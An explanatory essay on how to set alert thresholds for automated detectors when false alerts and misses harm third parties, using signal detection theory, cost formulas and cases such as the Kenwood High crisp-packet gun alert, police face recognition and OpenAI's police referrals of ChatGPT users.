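# Setting AI Alert Thresholds When Errors Fall on Third Parties

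## How an alert threshold trades false alerts against misses

An alert threshold is the score at or above which an automated system raises an alert, and someone has to choose it. A school camera system, for example, scores each object in view by how closely it resembles a gun. A phone scores a sudden jolt by how closely it resembles a car crash, and a program that looks for software flaws scores suspicious code.

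A low alert threshold helps the system catch more guns, crashes and software flaws. It also leads police to search a student who was holding nothing dangerous, ties up an emergency line while another caller waits, and sends volunteer programmers reports of bugs that don't exist. The student, the waiting caller and the programmers are third parties, meaning they don't run, buy or use the system. A cost to them is an external cost if it isn't charged to the operator, who runs the system and acts on its alerts. External costs make the threshold harder to choose than it would be if operators paid for every error, but part of the difficulty is statistical and exists no matter who pays.

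### Four outcomes

An alert system has four possible outcomes. An alert is a true alert if the thing the system looks for is present and a false alert if it is absent. If the system stays silent, the outcome is a miss when the thing is present and a correct silence when it is absent. Doctors and statisticians call a false alert a false positive and a miss a false negative.

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that set off an alert, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alert rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert.

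Errors happen because harmless and harmful cases can get the same score. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with invented figures for pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. Pressure ranges from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A threshold of 30 therefore misses diseased eyes with pressure below 30 and flags healthy eyes with pressure above it. Raising the threshold past 40 eliminates false alerts but misses every diseased eye in the overlap. Lowering it to 10 eliminates misses but flags most of the healthy eyes. Scurich (2022) argues that dangerous and harmless people also overlap on the scales of the algorithms behind airport screening and no-fly lists, however accurate the algorithms are, so any threshold trades one error for the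 other.

### Signal detection theory

The standard account of this trade-off is signal detection theory. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. Radar engineers later had to tell echoes from noise on a screen. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) follows the theory's main graph from post-war radar research into psychology, then radiology, then machine learning. The classic textbook is David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

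The simplest version of the theory uses two bell curves of equal width along a single line of evidence. One shows the scores of harmless cases, and the other, further to the right, shows the scores of cases where the detector's target is present. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the detector distinguishes the two kinds of case. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is a vertical line somewhere across the curves, and any case that scores to the right of it sets off an alert.

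Wixted gives an example that shows why the two need separate measures. Two people study 25 faces and then look at those 25 mixed with 25 new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%, so A seems to have the better memory. The theory gives a different answer:

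d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z turns a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The difference is about 1 − (−1) for A and 2 − 0 for B, so both come to 2. The two memories are equally good, but B needs less evidence before saying yes. A's criterion is at the midpoint, and B's is one standard deviation to the lenient side of it. By the same arithmetic, a vendor could move a product's threshold and raise its "accuracy" by ten points without improving the detector.

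Moving the threshold from strict to lenient and plotting the hit rate against the false-alert rate at each step produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a term that comes from radar. The curve starts at the lower left, where the system never alerts, and ends at the upper right, where it always does. It climbs steeply at first because loosening a strict threshold adds mostly harmful cases, then flattens as the added cases become mostly harmless and each further hit brings more false alerts than the last.

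Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with mammograms. Suppose a radiologist calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5%, which catches 80 of every 100 cancers and flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women. That is 15 more cancers found per 100 women with cancer and 30 more false alerts per 100 women without it. The radiologist's ability to read the images, as measured by d′, barely changes (about 1.7 at the 5% threshold and 1.6 at the 2% threshold).

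A better detector raises the hit rate at every false-alert rate, so its operator can choose between more hits and fewer false alerts. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read a set of mammograms unaided and, months later, read them again with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alert rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. Keeping the hit rate at 67% would instead have cut the false-alert rate from 20% to 8%. Among 1,000 patients in a referral hospital where 32% had cancer, the choice was between finding 42 more cancers and sparing 82 healthy women a false alert. An operator who suffers the consequences of misses but not of false alerts has an obvious reason to take the whole gain in hits.

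If nobody sets a threshold, the people reading the evidence will each use their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks. The 121 technicians who used ultrasound had false-alert rates ranging from zero to almost 100%. Some were much better at the job than others, but Swets and colleagues also attribute the spread to a total lack of control over the threshold each technician used.

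### Why most alerts about rare things are false

The hit rate and the false-alert rate don't measure how common the target is. The base rate does, as the target's share of all cases. Together, the three rates determine precision, the share of alerts that are true.

An early blood test for HIV shows how much this matters. Swets and colleagues report that it had a hit rate of 92% and a false-alert rate of 5%. They also give estimates of how many people were infected in four groups screened with such tests, all at the same threshold. The table shows the results we would expect from testing 100,000 people in each group. The last column is for a hypothetical test with the same hit rate but a false-alert rate of only 0.1%.

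| Group | Infected | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Precision with the better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 28 | 4,999 | 0.5% | 22% |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% | 47% |
| Military recruits | 150 | 138 | 4,993 | 2.7% | 58% |
| Methadone-clinic visitors | 45,000 | 41,400 | 2,750 | 94% | 99.9% |

Among the low-risk donors, nearly four out of five alerts from even the better test are false, because there are so many healthy donors that a tiny share of them outnumbers all the infected ones. As a rule of thumb, alerts about a rare target are more often true than false only if the false-alert rate is lower than the base rate. For these donors, that means flagging fewer than one healthy person in about 3,600. A second test helps, but not always enough. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for company employees, about 3 in 1,000 of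 whom were infected. Even after an employee tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13%.

Precision and the false-alert rate are easy to confuse, partly because people use "false alert rate" for both. Police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial of live facial recognition in October 2026. Cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and compared them with a list of people of interest to the police. According to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026), the system raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Those nine were 0.00065% of faces scanned and 3.08% of alerts. The police quoted the smaller figure, and Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Both percentages are correct. The smaller one measures how likely the cameras are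 to single out a passer-by by mistake, and the larger one measures how often an alert is wrong, which an officer needs to know when deciding how much to trust it.

A trial in London shows that a system can have a very low false-alert rate and still have poor precision. In six months at railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). The false-alert rate was therefore about 0.0002%, a third of the Australian rate, but the precision was zero, against 97% in Australia. One alert is far too few to judge a system by, and the force had already extended the trial to November. Still, a press officer could truthfully cite the false-alert rate and a critic the precision, and they would leave opposite impressions of the same six months.

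Published false-alert rates for London's Metropolitan Police include both shares of faces scanned and shares of alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force gave a rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The South West Londoner reports that the force's "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The latter figures must be shares of alerts, since no usable system would flag 87.5% of faces.

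Neither measure covers misses. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold for each deployment of the cameras. On 6 January in Ilford, east London, the threshold was 0.64, the watch list held 16,843 people, and about 18,285 faces passed the cameras. The cameras raised 12 alerts, all true. The record has no column for people on the list who passed unrecognised, and one would be hard to fill in because nobody knows who they were. To measure the hit rate, the police would have to put people on the list and deliberately send them past the cameras. Without the hit rate, a record with no false alerts could mean either an excellent detector or a very strict threshold.

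### Calibration

Some scores only rank cases. The 0.64 in the London record measures how closely two face images match, and doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that they show the same person. Other systems give their scores as probabilities. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the thing the system is looking for is present. Among all cases that score 0.2, for example, it should be present in one out of five, and the same should hold for every other score. In principle, an evaluator can check this by finding out the truth about each case that scored about 0.2 and counting how often the thing was present.

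Calibration differs from the ability to tell cases apart. A test that gave every military recruit in the table a score of 0.0015 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Halving every score a system produces would ruin its calibration but leave its ROC curve unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order. Flores and colleagues note that critics have long faulted the curve for omitting calibration.

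A score calibrated on one population can also be miscalibrated on another. At the methadone clinic, a positive result on the HIV test means about a 94% chance of infection. Software trained there that reported 0.94 for a low-risk blood donor with the same result would overstate the chance of infection by a factor of more than 150. An operator who buys a system tuned on one population and runs it on another where the target is rarer will see far more false alerts than the scores imply.

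### Which error is worse

If a score is calibrated, the threshold that does least harm depends only on how bad a false alert is compared with a miss, as Flores and colleagues show. Every threshold implies such a comparison, which can't be worked out from statistics. Choosing the threshold that gets the most cases right treats the two errors as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, Flores and colleagues point out, that would mean treating wrongful release as being as bad as wrongful imprisonment. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, was the most common measure at two of the three. Google's What-If Tool, which helps developers choose thresholds, also treats the errors as equally bad by default. Its cost ratio, which represents how bad a false alert is relative to a miss,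 is 1.0 unless someone changes it, according to Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*.

The makers of the early HIV tests chose their thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and a false alert meant throwing away a pint of good blood. Clinics later used the same tests to diagnose people, and a false alert meant telling someone healthy that they might have AIDS. Swets and colleagues found that the thresholds hadn't changed. They were supposed to reflect the harm of a false alert, which was now much greater and fell on the patient instead of the blood bank.

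It matters who is harmed by each error, and whether the person choosing the threshold is affected. The South West Londoner reports that London officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. The police had chosen the threshold, but Thompson was the one harmed by the false alert. If the cameras had instead missed a dangerous man, the person harmed might have been someone he went on to attack.

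## Who bears a false alert and who bears a miss

Thompson, the man London police held after a false face match, was a third party because he didn't run, buy or use the cameras. Using a system means receiving its alerts or choosing a product that contains it. A driver who buys a phone with crash detection is a user, even if she never thinks about the feature again, while a shopper who walks past a shop's face-recognition cameras is a third party.

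### Three kinds of third party

The person flagged is the easiest third party to notice. A false alert may lead to an awkward conversation, a missed train or a search at gunpoint, and the person usually knows that something happened.

Responders are the people who have to deal with the alert, such as police officers, ambulance crews and volunteer programmers. A false alert takes up their time and delays help for whoever needs them next. If an ambulance is sent to a crash that never happened, a caller who waits longer as a result will probably never find out why.

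False alerts also affect people who rely on later alerts. If most alerts come to nothing, the staff who receive them learn to expect nothing and respond slowly when a true one arrives, which harms whoever is in danger. This could happen months later, and nobody may connect the slow response with the earlier false alerts.

An operator who measures the harm from false alerts by counting complaints will hear mostly from people the system flagged. The delayed caller and the later victim may be worse off than any of them, but they can't trace the harm they suffered back to the system.

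### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

Calling someone a third party doesn't settle whether they have been treated unfairly. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts the people affected by a decision about a risk into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. One person can have more than one role, and the next step is to look for ethically troubling combinations. Hansson means this to supplement the usual analysis of how likely and severe each harm is, which leaves out justice and power.

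The owner of a home smoke alarm has all three roles. She chose the alarm, it protects her, and she hears it when burnt toast sets it off, so nobody else has much to object to. Problems arise when different people have these roles. Someone who is exposed to a risk but gets neither a benefit nor a say has the strongest complaint, especially if the decision-maker profits from the exposure. Someone who benefits but has no say has a weaker complaint. Compensation could make up for a lack of benefit, but it wouldn't give anyone a say.

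Misses and false alerts often harm different people, so we have to work out the roles separately for each error. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A miss harms the operator or its users | A miss harms third parties |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert harms the operator or its users | Home smoke alarm | Chatbot company that reports dangerous users to the police |
| A false alert harms third parties | Phone that calls an ambulance after a crash | Police face recognition in the street |

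An operator that considered only itself and its users would set the phone's threshold too low, because the delays from false alerts fall on other callers. It would set the chatbot's threshold too high, because users who resent being reported can leave, while the strangers at risk from a miss aren't customers. The table gives little basis for predicting the threshold for police cameras, because neither error directly harms the force. That threshold may depend on which error brings the force more blame.

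In a school, the same students can suffer from a false alert or a miss. They did not choose the system and cannot easily avoid it.

### Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced a gun detector called Omnilert in 2023 and was using it in all 165 schools by the following spring. The software searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how alerts are reviewed. If an object meets the threshold, the vendor's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them to the district. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they are supposed to call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

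On the evening of 20 October 2025, four boys were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a school-safety official from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
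| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The police therefore arrived about 17 minutes after the people responsible for checking the alert had correctly concluded that there was no gun. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes what happened next, based on the boys' lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them and their backpacks. They found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, adding that "that would have been a real problem".

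Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something near his hip, and not simply to the crisp packet. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators said zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police.

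Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training senior school staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the district loses control of the alert once the police are involved. After the officer called the precinct, cancelling the alert in Omnilert could no longer stop the police response.

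The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, published by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil-rights group that represents the students. The students allege an unlawful stop and search, inadequate school procedures and negligence by the vendor. They seek damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

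The district's superintendent defended the system within days of the incident. The district later said that the inspector general's report confirmed its account. It accepted the recommendations and retrained all its administrators, but won't comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert had maintained that the system worked as designed. After the lawsuit it apologised to the students, but WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) quotes it defending the practice of sending anything that might be a gun to human reviewers, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The company also pointed out that the district's staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was told.

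### The cost of a false alert depends on what people do with it

Omnilert's defence is partly right. A false alert that ends with a trained reviewer glancing at a picture costs very little, and it would make sense to accept a great many of them to catch one gun. What hurt the boys was the response to the alert. The cost can be written as:

expected cost of a false alert = cost of checking it + (chance that someone acts on it × harm they then do)

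Suppose a district judges that holding four innocent teenagers at gunpoint is as bad as losing $500,000. Besides the reviewers' time, each false alert then costs $10 if one in 50,000 leads to such a stop, and $1,000 if one in 500 does. The software and its threshold could be identical in both cases. A vendor therefore can't know how much its false alerts cost without knowing what its customers do with them, and a threshold that suits a careful district may be far too low for a careless one.

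The chance that someone acts also depends on how many people get the alert. Suppose each of 15 recipients independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert. The chance that at least one will is then about 1.5%, compared with 0.5% for five recipients. That supports the inspector general's doubts about the length of the list, though a shorter list means fewer people to object if the safety staff mistakenly cancel an alert about a real gun.

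We can't work out the actual chance from the published figures. The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would warrant a call to the police. But the Kenwood alert didn't warrant a call, and the police came anyway. To estimate the chance, we would need to know how often people act on alerts that they should have left alone.

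The lawsuit cites the inspector general's report for its claim that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. As Matthews notes, the figures don't necessarily show that. Some alerts were about replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert could be reasonable without requiring the police. The lawsuit also says the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. If that score were calibrated, nine out of ten alerts like it would involve a real gun. That is hard to reconcile with fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needing the police, unless scores that high were very rare.

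The 90% score also shows the limits of adjusting the threshold. The system would have needed a threshold above 0.9 to avoid the alert about Allen, and that might have made it miss many real guns. Making sure that the principal saw the cancellation would have spared the boys without causing any extra misses.

The harm from acting on an alert also depends on what responders believe. Officers who expect an armed suspect behave differently from officers who know that a camera flagged an object and nobody has confirmed it. The Lawyers' Committee recommends telling responding officers when a call came from an AI alert, and requiring dispatchers to check the alert's status before sending anyone. Checking the status would reduce the chance of a wrongful stop, and telling officers the source could make a stop less dangerous if it happened anyway.

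Separating the chance of a false alert from the harm it does also helps with the dispute about race. All four boys are Black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which, according to the Banner, considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees, and he also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and comparing false-alert rates between groups would show whether this software does. Davis's question about the principal is about how people respond to alerts. Even if the false-alert rates were equal, Black students would suffer more harm if people were quicker to act on alerts about them or if police treated them more roughly.

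### Is a protected student really a third party?

One could argue that Allen wasn't a third party, because the district bought the detector to protect students like him. Matthews reports that the district allocated $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student. On this view, a small risk of a false alert comes with the protection, much as a patient who agrees to medical screening accepts that the result could be wrong.

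Students also suffer from misses. In January 2025 a gunman killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, the same product has harmed students through both kinds of error, and a threshold high enough to prevent the system from ever mistaking a bag of crisps for a gun would leave some students in more danger.

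The comparison with a patient fails on consent, because a patient can refuse a test while students have to attend school. At Kenwood, students didn't choose the detector, set its threshold or receive its alerts. They fit the definition of a third party, though they are also among the people the system is meant to benefit. In Hansson's terms, they are exposed to the risk and benefit from the system but don't make the decision.

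Whether the threshold is fair depends partly on whether each student benefits. If the detector reduces each student's risk of being shot by enough to outweigh the risk of a wrongful stop, the district isn't sacrificing some students for the sake of others. Their remaining complaint is that they had no say. But an average can hide large differences, and the detector could benefit most students while leaving some worse off. A boy who often waits outside after practice spends more time in front of the cameras than one who goes straight home, and a student whom police are likely to treat roughly has more to lose from each false alert.

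Someone who walks a dog across the school grounds on a Sunday has an even stronger complaint, because the cameras expose her to the same kind of mistake but give her little or no protection. Residents who need the police while six police cars are at the school also have this stronger complaint. Ten members of the police department received the Kenwood alert, so the department was arguably a user of the system, but those residents weren't.

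Students who benefit from the system can also suffer harm that the district doesn't bear. The Banner reports that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him. The district provided counselling, and a court may still order damages. Any harm the district never has to pay for is still an externality, even though it falls on one of its own students.

### When the user bears the false alert

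OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be planning violence, and it reports some users to the police. If it reports a harmless user, that user may be questioned or arrested. If OpenAI fails to report a dangerous user, the victims may be strangers who have never used ChatGPT.

Users can object to false alerts by leaving, which neither Allen nor Thompson could do. After OpenAI disclosed that it might report conversations to the police, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed". Unlike Allen, users get no obvious protection in return for the risk of a false alert. The people at risk from a miss can't object by canceling a subscription, and most don't know they are at risk.

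OpenAI expresses its threshold in words. *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". At the time, OpenAI didn't refer users who seemed likely to harm themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy. That policy makes some sense, because a miss and a false alert both fall mainly on the user when the user is the one in danger, whereas silence about a threat to others protects the user's privacy at the risk of someone else's life.

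In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company's reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June, so the case hadn't met its threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

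O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criterion more flexible, because a dangerous user might never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criterion, it would have referred the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, confirms that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't spelled out those details.

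O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so the lower threshold cannot be attributed to one terrible miss alone. But she also wrote that a meeting with Canadian ministers that week had underscored the demand for further action, and she promised to strengthen the criteria again in light of the attack and to reassess the automated systems' thresholds periodically.

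The changes loosened the threshold and may also have improved the detector, since mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. We know the new criterion would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but we don't know how many harmless people who write similar things it would also catch.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI sent police and other authorities more than 200 referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were 200 million, OpenAI referred about one in a million during the quarter, so the false-alert rate would be tiny even if every referral was wrong. As with the London cameras, the false-alert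 rate doesn't measure precision.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

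If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, but if it is false, a man spent 54 days in custody because of a conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI decided whether to send the information but not how long the authorities would hold him, just as the school district couldn't call off the police by cancelling an alert. Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions, such as bans, but reversing a ban wouldn't get anyone out of custody.

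OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to breaking down referrals by country in the report. To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many referrals the police found groundless, and how many of the users OpenAI reviewed but didn't refer went on to hurt someone. A miss like Tumbler Ridge can become public without the company's help, while a false alert may be known only to the company, the police and the person they questioned.

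## The threshold that minimises expected cost, and what happens when a cost is left out

An operator that can say how bad each error is can calculate a threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard calculation, which compares the expected cost of alerting with that of staying silent for each case. The result depends heavily on whose costs the operator counts.

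### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose that a case is harmful with probability p and that correct outcomes cost nothing. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alert and C_M the cost of a miss. An alert is false with probability 1 − p, so alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a miss with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Alerting costs no more than silence when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_M, which rearranges to:

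alert when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alert costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 0.01, so the operator should raise an alert even when a case is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that a case is harmful divided by the probability that it isn't. The system should alert when the odds are at least the cost ratio, C_FA / C_M, so doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold.

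Software may not apply this rule by default. The default threshold in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is a probability of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* shows how to change it, using records of 1,000 German borrowers. Lending to someone who defaults costs the bank five times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, so the formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17.

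### When correct outcomes have costs too

A true alert is rarely free. An ambulance costs money to send even when the crash is real, and a police response to a real gun can end badly. With C_TA for the cost of a true alert and C_CS for the cost of a correct silence, Elkan's general formula is:

threshold = (C_FA − C_CS) / [(C_FA − C_CS) + (C_M − C_TA)]

The first difference is the harm an alert does when nothing is wrong, and the second is the harm it prevents when something is. Omnilert defended its alerts on the basis of C_M alone, but the threshold should depend on how much of the harm an alert would avert. If a shooting does 1,000 units of harm and an alert typically prevents a tenth of it, the formula should use 100. If alerts made shootings worse, the best policy would be never to alert, however terrible a shooting was.

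Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, using the German loan figures as his example. A bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, but the figures list the cost of refusal as 1 if the applicant would have repaid and 0 if not. This mistake doesn't affect the threshold, because the formula uses only the difference between acting and not acting in the same circumstances. But it distorts total costs, so it could mislead anyone comparing the bank's results across two groups of applicants with different default rates.

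### The rule in terms of evidence

Signal detection theory expresses the same rule as a threshold on the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a score is how often harmful cases produce that score divided by how often harmless cases do. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is harmful equal the odds before anyone looked at it, base rate / (1 − base rate), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the cost rule gives:

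alert when likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [(C_FA − C_CS) / (C_M − C_TA)]

The base rate appears here but not in the earlier formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. With a base rate of 1% and costs of 1 and 99, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the system should alert whenever the evidence favours harm at all. If the base rate were 0.1%, the evidence would have to favour harm by about ten to one. The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, so an operator lowering the threshold should stop when the slope has fallen to the value of the right-hand side.

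### Private and social thresholds

The formula can include anyone's costs, but people who use it often include only the operator's. Elkan advises measuring each outcome by whether it leaves the agent making the decision better or worse off. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the formula to alerts about cyberattacks, defines both costs as "operational costs". The "business metric" in the scikit-learn example includes the bank's lost profit when it turns away a good applicant, but not the cost to the applicant of going without the loan.

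Suppose each false alert also imposes an external cost, e, on someone else. The operator's private threshold leaves it out and the social threshold includes it:

private threshold = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

social threshold = (C_FA + e) / (C_FA + e + C_M)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gap:

gap = (e × C_M) / [(C_FA + C_M) × (C_FA + e + C_M)]

The gap is positive whenever e and C_M are positive, so an operator that ignores the external cost sets its threshold too low. Expressed as odds, the social threshold is the private one multiplied by 1 + e/C_FA, so the size of the mistake depends on the ratio of the external cost to the operator's own cost. If a false alert costs the operator a penny and someone else a pound, the operator's threshold is too low by a factor of 101 in odds, even though a pound is a small harm.

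An external cost of misses, m, lowers the social threshold, which in odds becomes (C_FA + e) / (C_M + m). This is higher than the private threshold only if e/C_FA is greater than m/C_M, that is, if the operator undercounts false alerts by a larger proportion than misses. Suppose a miss costs the operator 99 and a false alert costs it 1. If each miss also costs strangers 891 and false alerts cost them nothing, the social threshold is about 0.001, and the private threshold of 0.01 is about ten times too high. A chatbot company that thinks mainly about its users' privacy could make this error. If each false alert also costs a third party 9, the two omissions cancel and the private threshold is exactly right. Harm to third parties from false alerts is therefore not enough to show that a threshold is too low.

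### A worked example

Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, of whom 1% are carrying something dangerous. The detector has a d′ of 2. A miss costs the operator 99 and has no external cost. A false alert costs the operator 1 and the flagged person 9. Correct outcomes cost nothing.

The private threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. At this base rate it falls midway between the centres of the two bell curves, one standard deviation from each, so the system catches 84% of the dangerous people and flags 16% of the harmless ones. The social threshold is 10/109, or about 0.092, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. This makes the criterion stricter by ln(10)/2, or 1.15 standard deviations.

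The table shows the results of these two thresholds and of two others that an operator might choose if it misjudged the harm to the flagged person. The true harm is 9 in every row, and costs are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Harm the operator assumes | Threshold | Hits | False alerts | Operator's cost | Cost to people wrongly flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (private threshold) | 0.010 | 841 | 15,707 | 31,400 | 141,400 | 172,800 |
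| 4 | 0.048 | 577 | 3,520 | 45,400 | 31,700 | 77,000 |
| 9 (social threshold) | 0.092 | 440 | 1,557 | 57,000 | 14,000 | 71,000 |
| 19 | 0.168 | 309 | 618 | 69,000 | 5,600 | 74,600 |

Moving from the private to the social threshold cuts the total cost from about 173,000 to 71,000. But it raises the operator's own cost from about 31,000 to 57,000, so an operator that cared only about its own costs would not make the change. The people wrongly flagged gain about five times as much as the operator loses.

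The social threshold also misses 401 more dangerous people, so the system now catches fewer than half of all dangerous people. That is hard to defend in public, but catching those 401 would require 14,150 extra false alerts, or about 35 for each extra hit. At 10 each, those 35 alerts would cost about 350, while the miss they prevent costs 99. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable probably thinks that a miss costs more than 99, or that the flagged person loses less than 9, and should change those figures.

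A better detector does not remove the need to count the external cost. If d′ rose from 2 to 3 and the operator kept its private threshold of 0.01, the total cost would be about 73,000, slightly more than with the old detector at the social threshold. Moving the better detector to the social threshold would reduce the total to about 35,000.

### Measuring and adding the costs

An operator may not know whether being wrongly searched is nine times as bad as whatever a false alert costs the operator. Flores and colleagues cite an observation by Adams and Hand that experts can rarely state an exact cost ratio but can often give plausible bounds. The table suggests that bounds may be enough. An operator that put the harm at 4 or 19, when it was really 9, would be within about 9% of the lowest possible total. An operator that left the harm out because it was too hard to measure would be assuming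 that it was zero, which raises the total by far more than any other mistake in the table.

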